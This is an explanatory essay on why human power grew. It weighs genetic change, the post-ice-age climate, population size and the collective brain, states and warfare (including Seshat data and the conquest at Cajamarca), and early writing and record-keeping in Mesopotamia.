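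A rise of eleven points, or 0.74 standard deviations, would make people above today's one-in-740 level about 15 times as common, because a small change in an average has large effects at the extremes. That could matter if a few exceptional people produce most inventions. But world population grew nearly 2,000-fold over the same period, so the number of exceptional people would have grown by a similar factor without any genetic change.

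The timing is a more serious obstacle. The rise was mostly over by about 2,000 years ago. In Morris's estimates, the war-making capacity of the leading Western societies has grown about 2,000-fold since then, nearly all of it after 1500. Humanity's total energy use has grown about 70-fold since 1670 alone. If selection on these variants had nearly stopped by 2,000 years ago, it can't have caused either increase.

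The growth before that is less clear-cut. World population rose from about 4 million to perhaps 300 million by the time of Christ, and the scores rose fastest during the last three thousand years of that period, when the first large empires formed in the Near East and around the Mediterranean. A genetic change could have contributed a little to this growth. But the growth may also have caused the genetic change, since Reich's own explanation is that crowded Bronze Age life changed which variants were useful. Complex societies did not require the change, because states also arose independently in the Americas, whose peoples had separated from those of West Eurasia long before farming. Reich infers that the common ancestors of nearly everyone alive, about 70,000 years ago, already had the mental abilities needed to farm and build states.

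The premise of "no meaningful change" in inborn cognition is therefore defensible only in a weaker form: people in 10,000 BCE could have learned nearly everything that people learn now, and any later change in inborn abilities was minor beside the growth in human power. It can't mean that selection stopped or that average abilities stayed exactly the same. Pinker may be right that ten thousand years is too short for a new cognitive ability to evolve, but it is long enough for selection to shift an average, because every large population already contains thousands of genetic variants for selection to act on. The premise also covers only inherited abilities. Scores on intelligence tests rose substantially during the 20th century, much too fast for natural selection to be the reason.

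## Why did growth begin after the ice age, and why did it speed up?

Modern humans lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed or built a town. The archaeologist Colin Renfrew called this delay the sapient paradox. In *Archaeological Evidence for Mind* (2013), he dates our species to about 200,000 years ago, its main spread out of Africa to about 60,000 years ago, and all villages, towns and cities to the last 11,000 years or so.

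The puzzle arises only if early people were about as able as later ones. Renfrew (2006), in *Becoming Human*, infers this similarity from how people spread. Everyone alive has the capacity for language, including peoples whose ancestors separated when some went to Australia and others to Europe, so their shared ancestors probably had it too. The later selection found in ancient DNA doesn't remove the puzzle, because genetic scores for test performance rose fastest only after people in several regions had been farming for millennia.

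Renfrew's own answer begins with settled life. People who live beside their fields and herds need rules about who owns and inherits them, and people who trade what they have stored need ways to measure it. Nearly four thousand years ago, people in the Indus Valley were weighing goods against stone cubes of standard sizes. One shared convention makes others possible, as when weights and metalworking later made coins possible. This may explain why so much happened after people settled, but not why nobody settled down to farm 40,000 years earlier.

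### The climate explanation

In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) argue that nobody could have developed farming during the last ice age, at the end of the Pleistocene. Once the climate settled in the Holocene, they argue, nearly everyone with suitable land eventually had to farm.

Greenland ice cores, which record temperature and dust almost decade by decade, show that the ice-age climate was dry and often swung between warm and cold within a few decades. Sea temperatures off California varied by about 8°C over centuries and millennia, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. Droughts and floods that now come once a century might have come once a decade. Plants also grew more slowly, because the air contained about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 250 at the start of the Holocene.

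Farming takes a long time to develop. People have to breed the crops, find other plants to replace the protein in meat, and reorganise the year's work. Around Jarmo, in present-day Iraq, people took about 4,000 years to go from hunting and gathering to village farming, and that was a fast case. In the ice age, the climate would have changed many times over that long a period.

The second half of the argument is that competition spreads farming. Farmers get more food from the same land, so they outnumber their neighbours and can buy them out, convert them or drive them off. Richerson and colleagues compare this to a ratchet because groups rarely gave up farming, though some in southern Sweden did between 2,400 and 1,800 years ago.

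The Natufians, who lived in the Levant as the ice age was ending, settled in villages and gathered wild wheat and barley during a warm spell that began about 14,500 years ago. When the cold returned about 12,900 years ago, they went back to a mobile life. People in the region domesticated the plants only after the climate steadied about 11,600 years ago. Some archaeologists think that hardship during the cold spell prompted the first attempts at cultivation. Richerson and colleagues reply that the ice age had about fifteen similar swings and none of the others led to farming.

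They also reject the popular idea that human numbers grew slowly until wild food ran short and people had to farm. A population that grows by 1 percent a year when food is plentiful needs only about 920 years to go from 1 percent to 99 percent of what the land can support. At the same rate, 10,000 people could fill the Old World in about 1,400 years. Foragers must therefore have run short of food many times in the 30,000 years before the Holocene without taking up farming.

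The climate explanation is weaker for the previous warm period, which began about 130,000 years ago. Anatomically modern people may already have lived in Africa, yet nobody farmed. Richerson and colleagues think those people very likely lacked the mental and cultural capacity for it, although the climate may also have been less stable than in the Holocene. In *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, Richerson and Boyd likewise argue that the capacity for cumulative culture evolved before complex societies arose. On their account, intelligence mattered, but people had enough of it long before they farmed.

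### Separate origins

Richerson and colleagues list seven well-documented places where people began to farm independently, and two more, New Guinea and Amazonia, that were still controversial in 2001. Farming began in the Near East soon after the climate steadied and in northern China by 8,500 years ago. People in Mexico grew squash about 10,000 years ago and maize by about 6,200 years ago. In eastern North America, people domesticated sunflowers, goosefoot and their own squash about 6,000 years ago. Each group started with local plants.

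States also arose separately in different parts of the world. Renfrew dates the first cities of Mesopotamia to not long after 4000 BCE. Much later, and without significant contact with the Old World, people in Mesoamerica built great cities and ceremonial centres, and the Maya developed a full writing system. Cities, government and writing also developed separately in China.

These cases count heavily against the claim that civilisation arose as soon as humans were clever enough. The peoples of the Americas and Eurasia separated long before either began farming, so a late mutation for greater intelligence could explain farming in both places only if it had arisen and spread in both populations within a few thousand years. The end of the ice age, by contrast, affected everyone at about the same time.

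If farming had been equally likely to start at any time in the past 50,000 years, the chance that all four of the well-documented Old World centres would fall in the last 11,600 years is about 1 in 350. This rough calculation leaves out the American centres because people reached the Americas too late for a fair comparison. It doesn't prove that climate was the cause, since slowly accumulating knowledge could also have led to a late start everywhere.

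Farming did not begin quickly or everywhere once the climate became stable. Much of California resembles the Near East, but its people lived largely on acorns, seeds and game until Europeans arrived. Farming also doesn't lead to a state on any fixed timetable. The stable climate therefore explains why growth could begin, but other causes determined its pace.

### More people, more ideas

Growth also sped up, which a stable climate can't explain. World population grew by about 0.04 percent a year between 10,000 BCE and the time of Christ, by 0.07 percent from then until 1600, and by about 0.8 percent around 1900. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) explains this acceleration with a model that doesn't depend on any change in individual ability.

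Kremer assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. A better plough costs no more to invent if ten million people use it than if ten do. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast:

growth rate of technology = g × P

Here P is population and g is the inventiveness of the average person, which Kremer at first holds constant.

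The other assumption comes from the economist Thomas Malthus. When people can produce more food, they have more surviving children, until food per person is back where it started. Suppose that output is A × Pᵃ, where A is the level of technology and a is less than 1 because land is limited and each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output per person is then A ÷ P¹⁻ᵃ. For this to stay constant, population must grow 1 ÷ (1 − a) times as fast as technology. If a is two-thirds, for example, a 1 percent improvement in technology feeds about 3 percent more people. Putting the two assumptions together gives:

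growth rate of population = [g ÷ (1 − a)] × P = c × P

A bank deposit at a fixed interest rate grows exponentially. Here the interest rate rises with the balance, so growth is faster than exponential.

From estimates of world population over the past million years, Kremer finds that each extra billion people goes with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year. In 1500 there were about 425 million people, so the model gives 0.425 × 0.52, or 0.22 percent, which is a little over 900,000 additional people in a year. The historical estimate for the following century is 0.25 percent a year. The model also implies that each doubling should take half as long as the one before:

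| World population | Years in the model | Approximate years in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 425 million to 850 million | 225 | 285 |
| 850 million to 1.7 billion | 112 | 120 |
| 1.7 billion to 3.4 billion | 56 | 58 |
| 3.4 billion to 6.8 billion | 28 | 43 |

The close match in the middle rows is less impressive than it looks, because Kremer used the same population history to estimate c. That history is also uncertain. Newberry writes in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* that all the long-run series rely on educated guesswork. Kremer's main source for the period after 10,000 BCE is an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who joked that they had occasionally "pulled figures out of the sky". Kremer gets similar results from three other series, but Newberry warns that few, if any, such series are independent of one another.

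Random errors would tend to hide Kremer's relationship rather than create it, and nobody doubts that population grew far faster in 1900 than in 5000 BCE. It is harder to tell whether growth accelerated continuously or in a few jumps. Newberry's typical growth rates are roughly zero for foragers, 0.1 percent for farmers and 1 percent for industrial societies, which would fit either account.

A different mechanism could produce much the same curve. Stutz (2014), in *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth*, uses a model in which larger societies organise work and distribution in ways that let their land support more people. Stutz concludes that the modern population explosion had its roots in social changes long before industry. We can't tell from the population curve alone whether the extra people mattered as inventors or as members of better-organised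 societies.

### Regions that the sea cut off

Kremer therefore looked for a comparison between places. When the ice melted, rising seas nearly ended contact among five inhabited regions. Each presumably started with similar technology, and the larger ones had more people. If people are the source of ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. Kremer's figures for about 1500, just after Columbus had reconnected two of them, are as follows:

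| Region | Land (million km²) | People | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasia and Africa | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | tiny | none | 0 |

Kremer ranks their technology in the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were foragers with boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools. Tasmanians had none of these tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology were unrelated to a region's size, the five regions would have a 1 in 120 chance of falling into this order.

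But a larger landmass has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate as well as more people, and western Eurasia was unusually rich in large-seeded grasses. The model also gives the Americas a density of only 0.056 people per square kilometre, less than a sixth of Kremer's figure and even further below higher estimates of the population before Columbus. The comparison supports a link between size and technology, but five cases are too few to separate the effect of the number of inventors from that of everything else a continent provides.

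### The break after 1960

Taken literally, the equation gives an infinite population on a specific date. In 1960 the electrical engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated, presumably as a joke, that the date would be Friday, 13 November 2026; the actual population that day was a little over eight billion.

The population growth rate peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has fallen since. Kremer attributes the fall to rising incomes. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, people become richer, and richer parents have fewer children. A fuller version of his model includes this effect, so the fall doesn't refute the model, but the growth rate is no longer simply proportional to population.

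The economist David Roodman studied total output instead of population. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), he notes that for most of history, better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep mainly led to more people, but in the last century or so, births fell while living standards rose. Output kept growing, so it might show whether growth had continued to accelerate.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits a model with random shocks to gross world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. Starting from output in 2019, the fitted model makes it practically certain that output will become infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman calls this implausible and notes that the model doesn't account well for the steady growth of recent decades. If the model also included natural resources that people can use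 up, output would never become infinite, but explosive growth could lead to a collapse. Roodman concludes that the world economy tends towards instability over the long run. His 2026 revision contrasts the long historical record with the usual forecast that growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less.

The fit is not independent support for Kremer. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so estimates of early world product are little more than population estimates multiplied by a nearly constant income per person, and they contain the same guesswork. The steadiness of recent growth is also easy to explain. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* observes that if new ideas get harder to find, the number of researchers must grow just to keep growth constant. Growth accelerates only if extra output leads to extra people, as it did for most of history but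 no longer does.

### The collective brain

Kremer looks at the size of the population, but an idea spreads only among people who meet, trade or read one another's work. Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich call this network of people who learn from one another the "collective brain". In *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016), they argue that most inventions come from lucky accidents, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas, rather than from lone geniuses, so a society's rate of invention depends on how many people it connects, how accurately they learn from each other, and how much variety it tolerates.

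In an example from Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, having ten times as many friends to learn from matters more than being a hundred times as inventive. In one population, each person has a 1 in 10 chance of working out an invention alone, but has only one friend. In another, the chance is 1 in 1,000, but everyone has ten friends. Learning from a friend who has the invention works half the time. When the invention has finished spreading, about 18 percent of the first population have it, compared with 99.9 percent of the second. Henrich chose the numbers to make the point, and someone in the second population still has to come up with the invention.

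A network can also become too small to preserve the knowledge of its members. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, on which Kremer drew, describes Tasmania's isolation as the longest known in human history. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later stopped. In 2004 Henrich proposed that Tasmania had too few people to maintain difficult skills. Discover's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* summarises his proposal and gives the island's population as about 4,000 in the 18th century.

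In Henrich's model, everyone in a new generation copies the most skilled person in the last. Most do worse than their teacher, but a few do better by luck or experiment, and a larger population has more of these lucky few. The average skill changes in each generation by:

−d + v × (0.577 + ln N)

Here d is the typical loss in copying, v is how widely the copies vary and N is the number of learners. Skill declines when N is below a threshold that depends on d ÷ v. The threshold is about 1,700 people when that ratio is 8, about 4,500 when it is 9 and about 12,400 when it is 10. Simple skills have a low ratio, so they survive in small groups.

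The threshold is so sensitive that the model can't establish what happened in Tasmania. Nobody has measured the ratio for bone tools, and colonists' estimates of the original population ranged from about 2,000 to 20,000. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that Tasmanian tools were adequate for the conditions there, so people may have stopped making some because they no longer needed them. Kremer adds that Tasmanians probably invented a simple boat about 4,000 years ago, which is hard to reconcile with a steady decline.

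Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd ran a broader test in 2010. They counted the kinds of fishing tools that ten Pacific island societies used around the time of early European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones, but Yap had 43 kinds with fewer than 5,000 people and the Trobriand Islands had 19 with about 8,000. Ten societies make a small sample, and Hawaii's population was far larger than the rest.

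In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues objected that models like Henrich's depend on unrealistic assumptions about how people learn. They also cited comparisons of hunter-gatherers in which population size did not predict the complexity of toolkits. Collard's earlier work suggested that the risk of running out of food was a better predictor, because people in harsh places need more specialised equipment. Henrich and others replied that foragers learn from neighbouring groups, so the population of a single group is the wrong number to use. That is a fair reply, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody knows how many people a forager of the past could learn from.

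The case for a population effect is therefore stronger for the whole world over millennia than for particular groups of foragers. The world's population has grown about 2,000-fold since the early Holocene. The number of people who can learn from one another may have grown much more, because people then lived in many scattered networks and most people today belong to a single network.

This growth in connected brains is a third explanation of human power, alongside the two simplest, smarter individuals and better institutions. More people would produce more ideas even if they were no smarter and their rules stayed the same. Institutions still matter, because markets, schools and archives connect people who would otherwise never learn from each other. Good government may also make each person more inventive, which would mean a higher g in Kremer's equation.

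Kremer himself expects differences in g to outweigh differences in population over shorter periods and between countries. China and India together had about half the world's people in 1500, but industrialisation began in Britain. He also gives the example of Belgium, which did not invent most of the technology it uses but is rich because it has the skills and institutions to use it.

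## What did states and war contribute?

States made human groups far more powerful by getting strangers to work and fight together, and war between societies was probably one of the main reasons states grew. A million farmers who never act together can lose their land to an army of ten thousand, even if their larger population produces more ideas.

The first difficulty is that people gain by letting others do the work. Suppose that each of 1,000 households spends 20 days a year repairing flood damage, and that a dyke would prevent the floods if every household gave 10 days to building it. Every household would gain. But one household's share of the work protects it from only a thousandth of the damage, or 0.02 days of repairs, so it does better by staying at home. If an official catches half of the absentees, a fine worth 20 days' work is just enough to make turning up the better choice.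 A state can impose such fines on people who have never met one another.

Soldiers also need food that they don't grow. If a farming family can spare a tenth of its harvest, ten families can support one soldier's family, so an army of 5,400 needs taxes from 54,000 farming families. Commanders pass orders down through layers of officers. If each officer directs ten people, one commander's order reaches 10,000 soldiers in four steps.

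Supply limits how far armies can march. A porter who carries 25 kilograms of maize and eats one kilogram a day can deliver only 5 kilograms to a place ten days away, because he eats the other 20 on the way there and back. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the main reason that the Aztecs controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres, although their capital had at least 150,000 people. States with boats, pack animals or storehouses along the roads could send armies much further.

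### Organisation and weapons

Sargon of Akkad, who ruled Mesopotamia around 2300 BCE, boasted in an inscription that 5,400 men ate before him every day. Historians often treat these men as one of the first standing armies.

| Force | Soldiers | Main weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Sargon, about 2300 BCE | 5,400 | Bronze spears and axes, bows |
| Rome, 30s BCE | 250,000 | Iron swords and javelins |
| Napoleon's invasion of Russia, 1812 | 600,000 | Muskets and cannon |
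| United States, 2000 | 1.4 million | Aircraft, missiles, nuclear weapons |

Rome had about 46 times as many soldiers as Sargon, but both armies fought with muscle power, so most of Rome's advantage came from organising more people. Iron also helped, because it was cheaper than bronze and let a state arm more men. The comparison may exaggerate the growth, since Sargon's 5,400 soldiers may have been only his household troops.

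Napoleon's muskets were not much better than those of a century earlier. His army was large partly because France had made young men liable for conscription in 1798. The army's organisation failed in Russia, where it lost more men to hunger, disease, cold and desertion than to battle.

After that, weapons mattered far more than numbers. The United States in 2000 had just over twice as many soldiers as Napoleon took to Russia, but Morris's war-making score for the West rose 500-fold between 1800 and 2000. The two causes are still hard to separate completely, because only a rich and well-organised state can build an aircraft carrier.

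In earlier periods, states had less control over the progress of weapons. *Rise of the war machines* (2021), a study of military technology over almost 10,000 years, found that advances followed world population, contact between regions, ironworking and horse riding, and that a state's size and quality of government played no major role. A well-run state could use new weapons on a large scale, but it couldn't keep them from its enemies for long.

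### The Seshat databank

Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, started the Seshat databank with colleagues in 2011 (Turchin 2025, *Peter Turchin's new book*). Its researchers turn what historians and archaeologists know about past societies into numbers and yes-or-no answers, so others can test general theories on many societies at once.

For the 2022 study, Turchin and colleagues used 373 societies from 35 areas, dating from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE. They chose the areas so that each of ten world regions included places where complex societies arose early, late and in between. They then measured social complexity in three ways:

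- **Scale** combines the population, the territory and the size of the largest settlement on a logarithmic scale. A score of 6 means roughly a million people, and each further point means ten times as many.
- **Hierarchy** is the average number of levels in the army, the administration and the pattern of settlements.
- **Governance** is the share of 11 features that a society had, such as courts, full-time judges and promotion by merit. If chiefs ran the administration alongside their other duties, the coders recorded full-time bureaucrats as absent.

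They compared 17 possible causes, including farming, irrigation, markets, money, class divisions, religion and war. A simple correlation could not show which came first, because a large state can afford more weapons. So they tested whether each factor in one century predicted complexity in the next, after allowing for how complex the society already was. They tried more than 100,000 combinations of factors and preferred those that fitted well with few terms. Their equation for scale, with rounded coefficients, is:

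next century's scale = −0.24 + 1.2 S − 0.04 S² + 0.10 A + 0.00002 T + 0.16 W

S is the present scale, A is the yield of the land in tonnes per hectare, and T is the number of years since farming became common. W is 0 if a society has neither iron nor cavalry, 1 if it has one of them, and 2 if it has both.

In a region that had farmed for 4,000 years and harvested one tonne per hectare, societies without iron or cavalry would settle at a scale of about 4.7, or roughly 50,000 people. If both arrived, scale would rise by an extra 0.32 in the first century, about a doubling. It would eventually settle near 6.1, or a little over a million people, with about two-thirds of the rise (in logarithmic terms) coming in the first four centuries. This fits the history of Eurasia, where empires of unprecedented size appeared three or four centuries after cavalry reached each major region.

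Iron and cavalry had the strongest effect on all three measures of complexity. The yield of the land also predicted all three, and the general sophistication of weapons predicted hierarchy and governance. Public works, markets, money, class divisions and religion added little to the predictions or did so inconsistently. The complete models predicted about 90 percent of the variation in societies that the researchers had held back for testing, partly because most societies are about as large as they were a century before.

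Stateless people on the steppe north of the Black Sea invented mounted warfare, so large states can't have caused its invention, although it later spread to them. Farming alone was not enough to produce large states. They most often appeared about two thousand years after farming, and in 23 percent of the regions where farming was common by 500 BCE, none had formed by 1500 CE. After Europeans brought horses to North America, the Comanche came to dominate the southern Great Plains. In Hawaii, Kamehameha I used Western weapons to unite islands that several rival chiefs had ruled.

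### Objections to the coding and the causes

Some of the link between weapons and complexity may come from how complexity is defined. Professional soldiers and officers are two of the 11 features of governance, and the military chain of command is one of the three parts of hierarchy. A society that prepares for war therefore scores higher on governance and hierarchy almost by definition. This objection doesn't apply to scale, on which iron and cavalry still had a strong effect.

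Missing evidence is a more general problem. The coders recorded a weapon as absent if they found no evidence that people had used it. Large, literate empires leave more evidence than villages, so this rule could exaggerate the empires' advantage in weapons. A similar choice undermined an earlier Seshat paper on religion. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) recounts how the paper was retracted in 2021 after critics showed that it had treated most of the relevant missing data as evidence of absence. Using only the observed data reversed the result.

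The measure of war is also indirect. Turchin and colleagues counted weapons, armour and fortifications because they could rarely find out how destructive past wars had been. The two measures agreed closely in the societies where both were available, but those were the well-documented ones.

Iron makes better ploughs and axes as well as better swords, so some of its effect may have come through farming. Iron and cavalry also spread so nearly together that the researchers could not separate their effects. Something else that spread across Eurasia in the same centuries could also have caused the growth. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge this and call their method "insufficient for making absolute claims of causality". They also want more cases from Africa and the Americas. In 2026 the archaeologist Gary Feinman, the economist Oded Galor and the anthropologist Nikolay Kradin all disputed conclusions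 that Turchin had drawn from the databank.

The result makes a military explanation more plausible, but it fits poorly with the claim that institutions drive dominance, because in this study the institutions of government are mostly an outcome of farming and warfare. Turchin's theory still gives institutions an important role. Under threat, well-organised societies absorb or outlast those that are less organised, so effective institutions spread. The regressions test whether threats came before complexity, but not whether the better-governed side won.

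### Why did states arise?

In 1970 the anthropologist Robert Carneiro proposed that states began where the losers of wars could not leave. Defeated villagers in the Amazon could clear new land elsewhere, but those in the narrow valleys of coastal Peru had desert on both sides and had to submit and pay tribute. Recent work by David Schönholzer and Pieter François partly supports this idea. According to ggd.world's *The Origins of States*, they found that states emerged faster in rich environments that were hard to leave. But they also found that both cooperation and conflict grew faster there, so war may not have been the only route to statehood.

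Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali argue in *The Origin of the State* (2022) that cereals gave rise to states by making taxation possible. Wheat ripens at a known time and keeps for months, so a collector can arrive at harvest and carry it off. Cassava can stay in the ground until its owner wants it, and it rots soon after digging. Hierarchy was more likely where cereals had a larger yield advantage over root crops, and peoples who lived on roots had about as little hierarchy as those who didn't farm. In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar calls productive root crops "a curse of plenty" because they prevented states from forming.

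Turchin and colleagues found no support for grain as a cause, but Opie and Atkinson did in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation* (2025). They placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and estimated how often states had appeared with and without each kind of farming. Grain was the main crop in 84 percent of states and 52 percent of other societies. Their model implies that grain usually came before states, while intensive farming, such as irrigation, was as likely to come after as before.

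The model also estimates that no state arose without grain, yet 14 states in the sample, most of them in tropical Africa, relied on other crops. The estimate can be right only if those states formed with grain and switched later, which seems doubtful. *Bayesian phylogenetic analyses cannot be used to test hypotheses about the evolution of complex societies*, a critique of the paper, argues that the method can't identify causes at all.

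The two results may not conflict, because Opie and Atkinson examine what came before a government with at least three levels above the village, while Turchin and colleagues examine what makes societies of any size grow. Taxable crops could help a state form, and war could then determine how large it becomes.

James Scott, an anthropologist and political scientist, accepted the importance of grain but took a darker view of the people who collected it. *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*, by Opie and Atkinson, likens early states on Scott's account to Mafia protection rackets that forced people to grow grain and lived off the proceeds. Scott thought that some city walls were meant to keep taxpayers in as well as raiders out, and that many people were better off when a state collapsed.

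### Whose power was it?

Early states could become more powerful while most of their subjects became worse off. The economist Brad DeLong writes in his course notes, *WEEK 2* (2026), that people who took up farming became "shorter, sicker, and more unequal". Scott would add that their rulers helped keep them that way. Turchin also says that competition between societies brought oppression and inequality, but thinks it later favoured institutions that improved people's welfare.

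Whether a state's power counts as humanity's power depends on how the state uses it. A canal adds to humanity's power over nature by letting people grow more food, even though the king may take the surplus and the diggers may have no say in what happens to the harvest. An army mostly gives one group power over another. If two neighbouring kingdoms both double their armies, neither gains an advantage, and together they have fewer people left to farm. Part of the growth in military force since Sargon therefore cancels out across the species as a whole.

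### Cajamarca

In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro reached the town of Cajamarca, in the mountains of Peru, with 168 men and about 62 horses. The Inca empire stretched some 4,000 kilometres along the Andes and had perhaps ten million people. It had roads, storehouses and ranks of officials, each responsible for a group of between ten and ten thousand households. Turchin and colleagues note that it was the only very large empire in the Americas, and the one that had llamas to carry supplies. The emperor Atahualpa was camped near Cajamarca with an army of tens of thousands.

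Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a meeting. Atahualpa came into the town square with several thousand attendants, few of them armed for battle, and the Spaniards charged from the buildings around it. They captured Atahualpa and killed between 2,000 and 7,000 people, by eyewitness estimates, without losing a Spaniard. For the next eight months, until the Spaniards executed him, Atahualpa ordered officials to collect gold for his ransom and kept the army from attacking.

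Steel swords, armour and horses made the massacre possible. The Spaniards had few guns, and these mattered mainly for their noise. The Spaniards' advantage was greatest on open ground. When Atahualpa's half-brother Manco Inca rebelled in 1536, fewer than 200 Spaniards, with Andean allies, held Cuzco against a vastly larger army. But that year Inca forces also trapped Spanish relief columns in mountain gorges, rolled rocks down on them and killed more than a hundred men.

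Disease may have done its greatest damage before Pizarro arrived. The emperor Huayna Capac died in the 1520s, perhaps of smallpox that had spread south from the first Spanish colonies, although historians dispute the cause. His sons Atahualpa and Huascar then fought a civil war, which Atahualpa had only just won when the Spaniards arrived. Many of Huascar's supporters at first welcomed them as allies against the men who had killed their relatives. Later epidemics killed a large part of the population and made recovery harder.

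The Spaniards also gained allies among peoples whom the Incas had recently conquered, including the Cañari and the Huanca. The Huanca supplied food and thousands of porters and soldiers, and later submitted accounts of this help to a Spanish court. The popular picture of 168 men defeating an empire fits only one afternoon of a conquest that required tens of thousands of Andeans and lasted until the Spaniards captured the last independent Inca ruler in 1572.

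The case shows that a huge gap in power can open between peoples of similar ability. The ancestors of the Incas had built farms, cities and governments without help from Eurasia. Manco's soldiers also learned quickly from the invaders. By 1537 Manco had fought on horseback with a lance, and his men were using captured Spanish weapons. But they had no industry to make more steel and no immunity to Old World diseases, and they could not acquire either in a few years.

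The Spanish conquest of the Inca is less useful as evidence that better institutions win. Inca government was in some ways more impressive than Spain's, and its roads and storehouses helped the invaders move and eat. Because so much authority rested with the emperor, Pizarro gained the use of the whole chain of command by capturing him. The Inca state was organised enough to put tens of thousands of soldiers in the field, but that same organisation kept them from attacking while the emperor was a prisoner.

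## What did writing and record-keeping contribute?

Records let officials keep track of far more people, goods and promises than anyone can remember, and large states have rarely managed without them. In Mesopotamia, officials who already ran a large city invented writing for their accounts. But a state can keep records without writing. The Incas kept theirs on knotted cords and governed millions of people.

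The need for records grows quickly with population. A band of 30 people contains 435 possible pairs, few enough for everyone to remember who shares food with whom. A city of 40,000 contains about 800 million. If households deal with a single temple or palace instead of with each other, it needs only one account per household, but that is still more than any clerk could remember.

### From tokens to tablets

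Before writing, people in the Near East counted with small clay tokens. The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat dates the first tokens to about 7500 BCE, in early farming villages. In *Tokens and Writing*, she explains that cones, spheres and disks stood for measures of grain and a tetrahedron for a unit of labour. By about 3300 BCE, workshops in cities such as Uruk, in what is now southern Iraq, were supplying goods for temples to distribute. Schmandt-Besserat counts 350 subtypes of token from this period, including some for bread, beer and honey.

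Officials sealed sets of tokens inside hollow clay balls, probably as records of debts, according to Wilding, Schmandt-Besserat and colleagues. Nobody could see into a sealed ball, so officials pressed each token into the outside before sealing it. These marks made the tokens inside unnecessary, and scribes began to put the same marks on solid tablets. They then added simple signs for the goods.

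Later research has corrected parts of this account. In *Accounting in proto-cuneiform*, the Assyriologist Robert Englund accepts that the number signs came from simple tokens, because the marks on the balls match those on the first tablets. But he agrees with critics that Schmandt-Besserat overstated how systematic the tokens were and how much their varied shapes meant.

On the early tablets, a small round mark was worth ten of the next smaller sign when scribes counted pots, but only six when they measured barley. The numbers still depended on the goods, so it is doubtful that writing required the invention of abstract numbers, which apply to anything, as Schmandt-Besserat also thought. Archaeologists have found more than 300 tokens in an Assyrian building from after 1000 BCE, where officials apparently used them alongside cuneiform tablets. This casts doubt on the older view, repeated in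 Science News, that tokens were obsolete by 3000 BCE.

### A brewery account

One tablet, now in a Norwegian collection, has only a single entry. Englund (2024), in *Erlenmeyer archaic*, identifies it as a brewery account from about 3200 to 3000 BCE. The scribe wrote a quantity of barley, a period of 37 months, a sign that may mean a brewery, and two signs that scholars read as "Kushim", the name of a person or an office. The number signs add up as follows:

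3 × 9,000 + 1 × 900 + 6 × 30 + 1 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 28,086 units of barley

At about 3 kilograms per unit, this is roughly 85 tonnes, according to Guinness World Records' *Sanga Kushim*.

Few people could have read the tablet. A reader had to know which number system went with which goods, and the early accounts have no verbs, according to the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Cuneiform tablet*. An outsider therefore couldn't tell whether Kushim had received the barley, handed it out or still owed it, though officials in the same office presumably could.

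With the tablet, an official could divide 28,086 by 37 and find that the brewery's barley came to about 759 units, or 2.3 tonnes, a month. The official could then compare this figure with the amount of beer the brewery had delivered, even if a different clerk had been in charge three years earlier.

Scribes also learned to calculate how much grain a product should have required. In one school exercise that Englund describes, 6,000 items each took a thirtieth of a measure of grain, so the whole batch took 200 measures, or about 5,000 litres. If a baker had drawn 250 measures from the store, an official could ask what had happened to the other 50. Administrators used an artificial year of twelve 30-day months, which made rations easier to work out in advance. These methods let an official with an ordinary memory control a much larger store.

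### Goody and his critics

The British anthropologist Jack Goody gave the best-known explanation of why writing matters to large societies. In *The Logic of Writing and the Organization of Society* (1986), he traced its effects on religion, trade, government and law. He argued in part that writing lets claims outlast the people who made them. If two neighbours agree on a loan aloud and both die, their heirs have only the word of any witnesses. With a sealed document, the lender's heirs can still collect the debt or sell it. An inspector from another city can also check a written account against the goods in the store without having seen the transactions.

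Writing affects law in a similar way. Village elders can settle a quarrel using what they know of both families, but a written rule has to make sense to people its author will never meet. Around 1750 BCE, King Hammurabi of Babylon had nearly 300 rulings carved on a stone pillar, with an invitation to any wronged man to have them read aloud. Mullins, Whitehouse and Atkinson argue in *The role of writing and recordkeeping in the cultural evolution of human cooperation* (2013) that writing also strengthens reputations and group identity, which helps large groups cooperate.

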